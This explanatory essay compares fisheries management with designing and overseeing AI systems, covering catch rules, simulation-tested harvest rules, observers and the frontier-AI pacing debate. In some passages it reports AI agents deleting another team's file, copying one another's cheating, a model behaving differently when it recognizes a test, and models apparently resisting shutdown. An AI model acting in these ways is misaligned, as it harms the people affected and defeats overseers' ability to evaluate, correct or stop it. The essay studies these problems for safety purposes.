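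Adding scores can also blur the difference between meeting one goal and meeting all of them. Some training methods compare a group of answers and rescale their total rewards. In a group of two where one answer meets no goals, the other is reinforced equally whether it meets one goal or two. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them. The researchers also found that changing the weights didn't reliably make a model prioritize a hard goal over an easy one. It worked better to give credit for the easy goal only after the model met the hard one, a rule that resembles the floors in fishing.

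Cross and colleagues proved that a reward can include everything people care about and still lead to a very bad outcome if its weights are far enough off.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train several reward models to predict the same human judgements, which makes the prediction more reliable but leaves the objective unchanged. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 8, 8, 8, 7 and 1, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, but one model rates it very low. A cautious system picks the second, because it ranks answers by their lowest score or subtracts a penalty for disagreement.

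Thomas Coste and colleagues tested both rules in 2023, using a "gold" reward model as the true measure, much as Gao and colleagues had. With best-of-n sampling, the cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimization and improved performance by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

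Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion later that year. Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training). But the members often made the same mistakes, such as overrating answers written as lists, which left no disagreement to penalize. An ensemble also cannot detect a harm that the human judges never considered, because all its members learned from the same judgements.

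Written checklists have a similar weakness, as with the medical model that Yang and colleagues trained.

### When to widen the objective

When people can directly measure something the objective leaves out, the evidence favours setting a floor for it. In Farcas and Rossberg's simulations, a crude 10% floor saved far more species than switching from single-species fishing rates to the rates that maximise total catch. A floor doesn't require anyone to decide how much cod is worth relative to pollock. Somebody still has to choose its level, and what it protects differs greatly between 10% and 35%.

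Widening the objective is riskier when the optimizer must predict the effects that many attributes have on each other and then push towards the combination it calculates to be best. In that case, it helps to stay close to the present state and revise the plan often.

A developer could give the agent that deleted another team's file no credit unless that team's program still builds. This takes one automatic check, and nobody has to decide how many megabytes of free space a broken program is worth. But the check, like a bycatch cap, leaves anything it doesn't cover unprotected.

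## Testing rules in simulation and revising them in use

Farcas and Rossberg's simulated managers did worst when they trusted one slightly wrong model and pushed hard towards its optimum. Managers can instead assume that every model is wrong somewhere, and look for a harvest control rule that works acceptably under many of them. De Oliveira, Kell and colleagues note in *Managing without best predictions* that large experiments on real fish populations are almost impossible, so scientists test the rules on simulated ones, a method called management strategy evaluation. South African managers were the first to choose real catch rules this way, starting with anchovy, and the International Whaling Commission has used the method since the late 1980s.

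### Several possible oceans

Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, set out the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Turn the goals into numbers, such as the average catch, how much it varies, and the chance of the stock falling below its limit.
2. Build several simulated oceans that fit the real data but differ where scientists are unsure, for instance about how fast the fish grow or whether there are one or two stocks.
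3. Pick candidate rules that managers could really follow.
4. Run every rule in every ocean. Each simulated year, survey the stock with realistic errors, apply the rule to the survey result, remove the catch and let the remaining fish grow.
5. Compare the scores and keep a rule that does tolerably in all the oceans.

One such test, in *Hierarchical stock assessment methods improve management performance in multi-species, data-limited fisheries* (2020), simulated nine flatfish stocks over 32 years, with a new assessment and catch limit every year. A projection that instead holds the catch fixed exaggerates the risk, because real managers would respond to bad surveys.

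Here is a much smaller version, using Schaefer's model with K = 1,000,000 tonnes and no random variation. Each cell gives the yearly catch in tonnes and, in brackets, the level at which the stock settles, as a share of K.

| Rule | r = 0.4, accurate surveys | r = 0.25, accurate surveys | r = 0.4, surveys show double the true stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 80,000 tonnes a year | 80,000 (72%) | stock collapses | 80,000 (72%) |
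| Fish at F = 0.2 | 100,000 (50%) | 40,000 (20%) | stock collapses |
| Fish at F = 0.12 | 84,000 (70%) | 62,400 (52%) | 96,000 (40%) |

A manager who was sure that the first ocean was the real one would choose F = 0.2. The third rule catches 16% less there, but it is the only rule that never loses the stock.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

In 2022 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a simulation-tested rule for bluefin tuna that sets one catch limit for the western Atlantic and another for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. According to ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, the simulations gave a 60% probability that both stocks would be neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing over the next 30 years.

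ICCAT's rules also allow managers to set such a formula aside in "exceptional circumstances", which include evidence that the stock is in a state the simulations had treated as implausible. In 2025 a new genetic method, which estimates the number of adults from how often close relatives turn up in samples, suggested that the western stock was healthier than the simulations had assumed. The middle estimate of its biomass in 2016 rose from about 0.7 to 1.0 times B_MSY. The new estimate was within the range scientists had tested, but they couldn't agree on whether it counted as exceptional, so they gave the commission two sets of limits, one from the adopted rule and one from a version retuned to the genetic data.

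| Yearly limit (tonnes) | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 |
| 2026–2028, adopted rule | 48,403 | 2,568 |
| 2026–2028, retuned rule | 45,191 | 2,963 |
| 2026–2028, commission's decision | 48,403 | 3,081.6 |

The commission chose the higher of the two figures in the east and exceeded both in the west. The adopted rule would have cut the western limit by 6%, but the commission raised it by 13%, to exactly 120% of the rule's figure. Under the protocol, a catch up to 120% is not an exceptional circumstance, as ICCAT (2025) notes in the text of the measure, so the commission treated a tolerance for overshooting as a target. ICCAT (2025) announced the increase as "based on the current management procedures".

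The western increase may do little harm, since it is only 4% above the retuned figure. But the commission accepted the genetic evidence only where it allowed more fishing. The same evidence would have lowered the eastern limit by about 3,200 tonnes. Under the measure, limits for 2029–2031 are to follow the rule strictly, but a review before then may change the rule.

Countries can also weaken a rule when they apply it. The EU has objected to a US plan to count commercial but not recreational catches against the American quota, because the rule covers all fish killed by fishing.

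Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) credits the rule with helping both populations keep growing. But the recovery began with stricter management in the late 2010s, so it is too early to say how much the rule has added. North Atlantic albacore is managed under a similar system, and ICCAT's *NALB MSE* (2025) records no exceptional circumstances since 2022. For Pacific bluefin, scientists compared 16 candidate rules, and a joint working group recommended an interim procedure. According to the WCPFC, the procedure already contains a temporary exception for 2027–2028, which loosens the cap on how much the catch limit may change.

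### What the simulations leave out

The commission judged the candidate bluefin rules on stock status, safety, stability and yield, all of which concern bluefin and the people who catch them. A simulation can't reveal harm to an animal it doesn't include, such as a shark that dies on the same longlines. Most of these simulation tests have covered single species, according to Punt and colleagues, although scientists have also used them to design limits on the deaths of marine mammals and seabirds. ICCAT's *Multi-stocks Tropical Tunas MSE* describes a test that covers bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack together, but all three are target species.

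Another weakness is what *spatialSim* (2021) calls "home cooking". The person who builds the simulated ocean often also built the assessment model being tested, with similar assumptions in both, so the results look better than they should. Having different people build the two would help. Punt and colleagues recommend testing rules on a range of simulated oceans wide enough that later data should narrow it, and holding reviews on a fixed schedule. Reviews also matter because nature changes. Managers of Pacific sardine had to revise a tested rule when new data changed the estimated link between ocean conditions and the number of young fish.

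### When the best forecast gives the worse outcome

Boettiger (2022) shows in *The Forecast Trap* how choosing the model that best predicts a stock can go wrong. Testing a rule in many simulated oceans may therefore be worthwhile even when one model clearly predicts best.

In his first example, a manager controls fishing for herring and striped bass and also wants to protect cormorants, which eat herring. Cormorants count for half of the score and the two catches for a quarter each. The simulated ecosystem has five species, including three kinds of herring that the manager can't count. Model A forecast the bass and cormorants accurately, but the policy that scored best in model A led to steady declines and only 38% of the attainable score. Model B forecast badly, yet the policy chosen with it scored almost as high as possible.

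A second example, with one stock, shows why. The best long-run policy is to hold the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the rest. A model therefore must put the growth curve's peak at the right stock size, but the peak's height doesn't matter. In Schaefer's equation the peak is at K/2 whatever r is. If a manager believes r is 0.8 when it is 0.4, a stock of 500,000 tonnes will grow by 100,000 tonnes instead of the predicted 200,000. Despite this error, the manager still keeps the stock at the right size. The growth curve in Boettiger's better forecasting model was closer to the truth overall but peaked at too small a stock size, so using it led to overfishing.

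Learning from experience made things worse. Boettiger had a manager start out 99% confident in the model with the good policy and update that confidence each year. After one year of data, the manager had switched almost entirely to the better forecaster. The manager had no warning of the loss that followed, because the forecasts kept coming true. The economic value of the fishery was 58% lower than under the good policy, and 32% lower with 42 candidate models.

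Boettiger's simulations prove that the trap exists, but they can't show how common it is. With enough data, the trap would disappear if the true model were among the candidates. He suggests considering more kinds of model, and sometimes trying catches that are not optimal under any of them. Fishing less for a few years, for example, would bring the stock to a size at which the favoured model's forecasts fail. A manager could also do without forecasts, raising the catch slightly when the stock has grown and lowering it slightly when it hasn't.

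A reward model that is accurate on average but misleading among the best answers sets a similar trap for AI developers.

### AI agents that set catches

Reinforcement learning can also produce a catch rule without forecasts. In *Pretty Darn Good Control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to set catches in four simulated fisheries. The first had one species. The others had two competing species and a predator that ate both. The fleet caught one of the competitors in the second fishery and both in the third and fourth. In the fourth, the growth rate of one competitor also halved over 100 years, as a crude stand-in for climate change.

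Each run lasted up to 200 years but ended early if any species, including the predator, fell to roughly 5–10% of its natural level. The agent's reward was the total catch, minus a penalty if the run ended early. The researchers compared the agent with the best versions of two classical rules. Constant mortality takes the same share of the stock every year, and constant escapement takes everything above a set stock size and nothing below it.

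With one species, the agent learned roughly the constant escapement rule, and in the second fishery all the methods did about equally well. In the two hardest fisheries, the agent earned more than either classical rule and caused fewer near-extinctions. It had learned a form of constant escapement whose threshold depends on the other species, so it fished the prey less when the predator became scarce. More cautious versions of constant mortality also prevented most near-extinctions, but they reduced the catch considerably.

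The agent had a reason to protect the predator because a near-extinction reduced its reward. But the penalty was 100 divided by the year, so it fell from 10 points in year 10 to about 0.5 in year 190. In the one-species fishery, the agent fished hard even when the stock was very low. The researchers think it learned this early in training, when catching the last fish before a collapse earned more reward than sparing them.

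Montealegre-Mora and colleagues gave the agent the exact size of every population, and its harvest decisions were carried out exactly. They also randomly varied the parameters of the hardest fishery and trained a new agent for each variation. These agents still outperformed constant escapement, but the result doesn't show how an agent trained on one fishery would manage a different one, which is what management strategy evaluation is meant to test. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) moved closer to real conditions by giving agents only imperfect measurements of total biomass and average fish weight, in a model that tracks the ages of the fish.

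### Changing the proxy during use

Some problems will appear only in use, however good the tests are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to include a designer who checks on the robot at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

This alone guarantees no gain. Their Proposition 3 states that the best worst-case result is zero gain, which the designer gets by switching the robot off immediately. Otherwise, the robot might increase the proxy slightly by destroying a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out, even before the first check.

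They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for the proxy and wastes none of them. They also define the sensitivity of each attribute i as

sensitivity = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much true utility rises per unit of resources spent on it. Under Theorem 3, if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and gives them the same value as the principal would, any increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. This is because resources move from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

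In the earlier example with x units of catch and y of seabirds, the sensitivities are 1/(2x) and 1/(2y), so the scarcer attribute is always more sensitive. Birds are scarcer at (8, 6), so they should be the proxy there. As the robot gives up catch for birds, true value rises from 14 to a peak of 14.14 near (7.1, 7.1), falls back to 14 at (6, 8), and ends at 10 if the robot continues to (0, 10).

By Proposition 4, the designer can take a series of such steps, each an improvement, provided the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood between checks. Whether it can depends on its speed multiplied by the time between checks. If the robot adds half a unit of birds a month and people check every two months, they find the state at (7.1, 7), close to the best one. If it adds half a unit a day and they check monthly, the catch has been zero for three weeks by the time they check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell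 describe this as a requirement that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react. The robot must also not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy.

Proposition 4 guarantees only that the outcome improves, but if the robot also holds every attribute missing from the proxy constant, Proposition 5 guarantees the best outcome. The designer then puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and updates that selection as the world changes, so that each step moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most.

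These results assume efficiency, so they apply only to harm by trade-off. A designer who relied on them would still need other protection against by-product harm, which includes most bycatch.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth objects that this method requires the measurements that proxies are meant to avoid. The designer must be able to measure every attribute, because any of them might become the most sensitive one, and must also know true utility to calculate the sensitivities. In the eastern Pacific tuna fishery, for example, nobody has surveyed the dolphins since 2006, so officials couldn't calculate how much another thousand dolphins would matter, even if everyone agreed on what a dolphin was worth.

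Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", requires the designer only to sense whether things are getting better or worse. The designer picks the best available proxy, lets the system optimize it, stops when true utility starts to fall, and looks for a better proxy. This is close to Boettiger's rule of adjusting the catch according to whether the stock grew. Chill optimization may never reach the best state, and true utility might fall from the start, but it prevents a long decline.

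Neth acknowledges that it can be hard to know when to stop. Effects may be delayed, and a decline may have another cause, such as the cold water that hurt northern cod. In the joint-catch model, a slow-growing species with r = 0.1 and a fishing mortality of 0.1 loses only 9% of its numbers in the first year. If surveys can be off by 30%, managers may need more than four years to be sure of the decline. If fishing then stops completely, the species takes about 21 years to return to 95% of its natural level.

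### How AI systems differ from fish stocks

AI developers have an easier job than fisheries scientists in one respect, because they can run the actual system thousands of times before release, in many settings, and score its side effects as well as its task performance. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios serve much the same purpose as a set of simulated oceans.

But fish don't notice an assessment, and a harvest control rule gives the same catch limit for the same survey result in a simulation and in a real fishery. A language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, as GPT-5.5 did. Adding scenarios fixes a narrow test, but it doesn't help much if the system can tell that all of them are tests, so developers would also need tests that closely resemble real use.

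They could also copy exceptional circumstances by listing in advance the conditions under which an agent must stop, such as access to a tool that no test included. The bluefin case suggests letting someone who doesn't profit from carrying on decide whether to stop, and leaving no tolerance that people can routinely use up.

The largest difference is probably speed. Most fish stocks change over years, so an annual assessment is often frequent enough, while a software agent can delete a shared folder in seconds. Under Proposition 4, developers can either slow the system down or check it more often. They could hold every irreversible action until a person approves it, which is slow but doesn't require measuring true utility. Automated monitors can run far more often than human reviews, but they check only for problems their designers thought of. Frequent checks also do little about slow harm.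 A recommender that gradually changes its users' habits poses the same difficulty as the slow-growing species.

Stopping an AI system may also be harder than closing a fishery. When Canada closed its main cod fishery in 1992, the cod couldn't interfere with the closure, and any boats that kept fishing were visible. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being switched off, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. A developer that has released a model's weights for download can't switch off other people's copies. If the developer keeps control, though, repairs can be much faster than in the sea. It can go back to an earlier version in minutes and restore deleted files if someone backed them up.

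## Many fleets, many regulators and many AI systems

A developer can slow down its own AI system or restore an earlier version, but it can't do either to a competitor's. Fisheries have had this problem for much longer. Several fleets usually share a stock, often under different governments, and a fleet that holds back leaves more fish for the others to catch.

### Why each fleet fishes on

The economist H. Scott Gordon analysed this problem in 1954. Suppose n equal fleets share the stock from the earlier examples, with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000,000 tonnes, and fishing only breaks even once the stock is down to 20% of K. Each fleet chooses its own fishing mortality, f, and these add up to F. Measured in tonnes of fish, the yearly profit of one fleet in the long run is

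f × K × (1 − F/r − 0.2)

The bracket is the gap between the stock and its break-even level, as a share of K. A fleet that fishes harder raises its own f but shrinks the bracket for everyone. If each fleet makes its most profitable choice given what the others do, the total is

F = n/(n + 1) × 0.8r

The last column of the table adds a bycatch species with r = 0.1, which the gear catches 35% as easily as the target.

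| Fleets | Fishing mortality | Target stock, share of K | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Total profit, compared with one fleet | Bycatch species, compared with unfished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 60% | 96,000 | 100% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 47% | 99,600 | 89% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 33% | 88,900 | 56% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 27% | 79,300 | 33% | dies out |
| Very many | 0.32 | 20% | 64,000 | none | dies out |

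Five fleets would all do better if they agreed to fish as lightly as a single owner would. But if four keep to that agreement, the fifth does best by tripling its fishing. Its profit then rises by 80%, each of the others loses 40% of its profit, and the bycatch species falls from 44% to 22% of its unfished numbers.

A catch limit prevents this only if it applies to every fleet, including boats that register in other countries to avoid it, as American tuna boats did. Having a single owner doesn't fully solve the problem either. The lone fleet in the first row fishes less to save on costs, and it spares the bycatch species only by accident.

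### Regulators with one species each

Regulators can also interfere with each other's goals. On the US East Coast, one board of the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission manages menhaden and another manages striped bass. The menhaden target assumes that anglers catch striped bass at the target rate for bass, but the menhaden board doesn't control the bass catch.

Political borders rarely match ecological ones. Cowan, Rice and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges for Implementing an Ecosystem Approach to Fisheries Management*, give the example of Canada's Pacific sardine fishery, whose food web extends to the southern Baja California peninsula in Mexico. No single boundary would suit everything, because some seabed communities vary over tens of kilometres while some predators migrate across a hemisphere.

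Cowan and colleagues distinguish two ways to widen management. An "ecosystem approach" keeps the existing agencies and adds other species and habitats as the science allows, which lets the agencies put off the hard problems. Under "ecosystem-based management", managers start from the whole ecosystem and then decide how much fishing and other use it can bear. That requires new laws, and fisheries agencies would have to give up some independence, which most don't want to do.

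### How often ecosystem knowledge changes a catch limit

In 2016 Mette Skern-Mauritzen and colleagues reviewed about 1,250 fish stocks around the world. They found that managers used information about the ecosystem, such as predators or water temperature, to set short-term catch advice for only 24 of them, or 2%. In 2019 Kristin Marshall and colleagues reviewed more than 200 US stock assessments and found more progress, but many of the assessments mentioned ecological interactions only as background. The assessments included the physical environment about twice as often as predation.

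Critics of ecosystem-based management usually object that data are lacking, models are too complex and legal duties are unclear. Wesley Patrick and Jason Link argued in 2015 that these objections were "myths", since managers already had a mandate and could begin with the information they had. Defenders of current practice add that agencies have done much of the work without calling it ecosystem-based management. The Bering Sea ceiling, bycatch caps and closed areas all protect more than the target stock, but a review of the information used in catch advice doesn't count them. Cowan and colleagues also name bycatch limits and forage fish rules as the main exceptions to the general neglect of ecosystem properties.

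The defence is fair for bycatch and seabed damage, which managers can reduce without a model of the food web. It is weaker for predators that lose their food, because only a lower catch or a closed feeding ground helps them, and somebody has to work out how much to catch or which area to close. Even better information may not be enough. The menhaden board had reference points based on striped bass, but its cut was less than half of what those reference points required.

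AI companies' policies could leave a similar gap. How often a bad test result has delayed or changed a release matters more than how many risks a company lists.

### When fishers don't believe the count

Fishers often dispute the science behind catch limits. *Observability and Stakeholder Conflict in Resources Management* (2024) estimates what cod fishers on Georges Bank, off New England, stand to gain by doing so. In an earlier survey of the region's fishers, only 7% thought the science behind management was accurate.

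The decline in cod was real. The share of survey tows that caught no cod rose from 42% in the 1970s to 65% in the 2010s, and tows that did catch cod brought up much less. Fishing crews' doubts about the decline are understandable, because crews go where they expect cod, while a research vessel samples places at random and often finds none. Regulations also affect what crews see, because wide meshes let young fish escape and closed areas keep boats away from spawning adults.

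The researchers assumed that the fishers' objection was correct. They replaced the survey's empty tows with simulated catches, based on what commercial boats had landed in the same places, and reran the official 2012 assessment. The estimated spawning stock for 2011 rose from 22,058 tonnes to 47,310, before a correction for known bias. They then projected the fishery under the official limits and under the higher limits that the fishers' version would justify.

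Over three years, boat owners who trusted their own version of the assessment would expect the higher limits to earn them $70–85 million more, depending on how heavily they discounted future income. The three largest businesses alone would expect $17–20 million, far more than a lobbyist costs. If the official assessment was right and managers raised the limits anyway, owners would still gain $67–80 million in those three years. But the stock would start to shrink by 2021 and crash by 2025. By 2030 owners would have lost between $7.7 million and $520 million overall, with the smallest loss for those who discounted future income most heavily.

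The study simulated these incentives and didn't measure actual lobbying. It also assumes the official model is correct, although reviewers rejected an update of that model in 2015 because its estimates kept shifting as new data arrived. The short-term result seems more reliable because it holds whether or not the fishers are right.

People who work with an AI system every day may have a similarly skewed view, because they mostly use it for tasks it does well. The developer's income depends on that use, so users and developers both have reason to doubt an outside evaluator who reports rare failures.

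### Observers and cameras

An observer on a fishing vessel records what the nets bring up, including what the crew throws back. The vessel limits on dolphin deaths depend on such counts. But crews may behave differently when someone is watching. In New England, analysts found that boats tended to make shorter trips and land less fish with an observer aboard, so those trips did not represent unobserved trips well.

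Cameras cost less per trip and can run all the time. After New Zealand began fitting them to inshore boats, crews reported nearly seven times as many dolphin captures as before, according to official figures released in 2024. Dolphin captures are rare, so that ratio is rough, but reported discards of fish also rose by almost half. The most likely explanation is that crews had been leaving captures and discards out of their logbooks.

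Reviewers can check fishing logbooks by watching only a sample of the footage from each boat. In British Columbia's hook-and-line fishery, every boat carries cameras, and reviewers compare a random tenth of the footage with the skipper's logbook. If the two disagree badly, the skipper may have to pay for a review of the rest. If a skipper falsifies ten hauls, there is a 65% chance that reviewers will check at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For 30 hauls, the chance is 96%.

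Reviewing a random sample of AI agents' sessions would have the same advantage. An agent that behaves better when it recognizes a test could not tell which sessions would be reviewed, though reviewers would still have to spot any harm in the logs.

### AI agents with a shared lake

The GovSim simulation tested whether language models could avoid the outcome in the lower rows of the table. The original 2024 study, *Cooperate or Collapse*, measured the survival rate, which is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months. It pooled runs involving the lake, a pasture and a river that factories polluted.

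GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the other models never lasted the year. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% more. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount added four months to the average survival time.

The researchers also put a newcomer who cared only about its own profit into a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already settled on a way of sharing. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three runs in 15. This may be partly chance, but in some runs the newcomer took a large first catch and then adjusted after the others objected.

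The 2025 *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to fish more sustainably.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the game. Each agent needed seven units of fish a month, and any agent that ran out left the game permanently. In half of the runs, agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, and were bound by those that passed. A run succeeded if it lasted twelve rounds and no agent starved.

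| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking, with nothing to spare | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking, too small for all five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the third row, the agents often proposed laws that would have saved the group by expelling a member, but then voted those laws down. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised success in that row from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents shared out the reserve instead of expelling anyone. These agents could make rules to prevent waste, but they rarely agreed on who should lose when there wasn't enough for everyone.

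AI agents also copy each other's cheating. Vaid's 2026 study ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

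In the fishing model, a fleet overfishes because overfishing is profitable. Vaid's agents, however, seem to have learned from each other that they could cheat, and penalizing one offender may not undo that. Low cheating rates for single agents are therefore less reassuring than they look. The lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests was 0.8%. If each agent in a group of 256 has that chance of cheating on its own, there is an 87% chance that at least one will cheat and the others could copy it.

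### Outside checks on AI companies

Competition between AI companies resembles competition between fleets if caution costs a company sales while the harm falls on everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned in September that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts, each of which has a rough counterpart in fishing:

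| Proposal for frontier AI companies | Fishing counterpart |
|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks of each new model and disclose serious incidents | Skippers' logbooks |
| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models | Surveys by research vessels |
| Outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee | Onboard observers |
| A much stronger model may not help improve future models for its first 60–90 days | A closed season |
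| An agency can block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards | A stock limit that closes the fishery |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work on site. Experience in fishing suggests that access alone will have little effect. Observers on tuna boats made a difference because a captain who reached the limit had to stop setting nets on dolphins. An evaluator's findings would need a similar consequence, and the proposed power to block training or release could provide one. But an evaluator would often have to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and that judgment is far easier to dispute than a count of dead dolphins.

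The waiting period would give evaluators time to study a model before it speeds up work on the next one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the world would change less between checks. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the period could get longer.

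Several critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive about waiting periods but wants longer ones. According to a model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates are middle values from very wide ranges.

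Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, American companies could perhaps slow down together and stay ahead of China. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than the American lead, and therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and an attempt at an international deal. Amodei also wants coordination with China but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The tuna boats that changed flags give some support to Lifland's concern about countries outside the rules, but a treaty can also stall, as the krill negotiations have.

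Voluntary restraint can still spread. Amodei argues that other companies copy good practices once job candidates start asking for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. The American canners' refusal to buy tuna caught with dolphins probably did some good, but their customers had heard about the dolphins. Customer pressure is less likely to work on a risk that customers can't see.

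### Who decides what to give up

Observers and evaluators can report how much harm an activity does, but somebody still has to decide how much is acceptable. In US fisheries, the regional councils decide, within the maximum that scientists set. Council members include state officials and people who fish for a living, so some of the people who would lose income if catch limits were cut have a vote. Most of the public takes no part, though they might care more about seabirds than about pollock.

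Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same objection to letting AI companies police themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's answer is a proposed federal law that would set a minimum standard, let states go further in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports all of that. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that it gives government no role in enforcing them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people argue about "pacing" without agreeing on what it would involve or how to enforce it.

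How a choice is presented can also decide the outcome. Rehm showed agents several versions of a law that expelled a member of the fishing group. When the preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, 8% voted for the law. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview named nobody, 55% did. Showing them the full text didn't close the gap. For much the same reason, fishing councils may find it easier to agree on a total, such as the Bering Sea ceiling, than on which fleets will catch less because of it.
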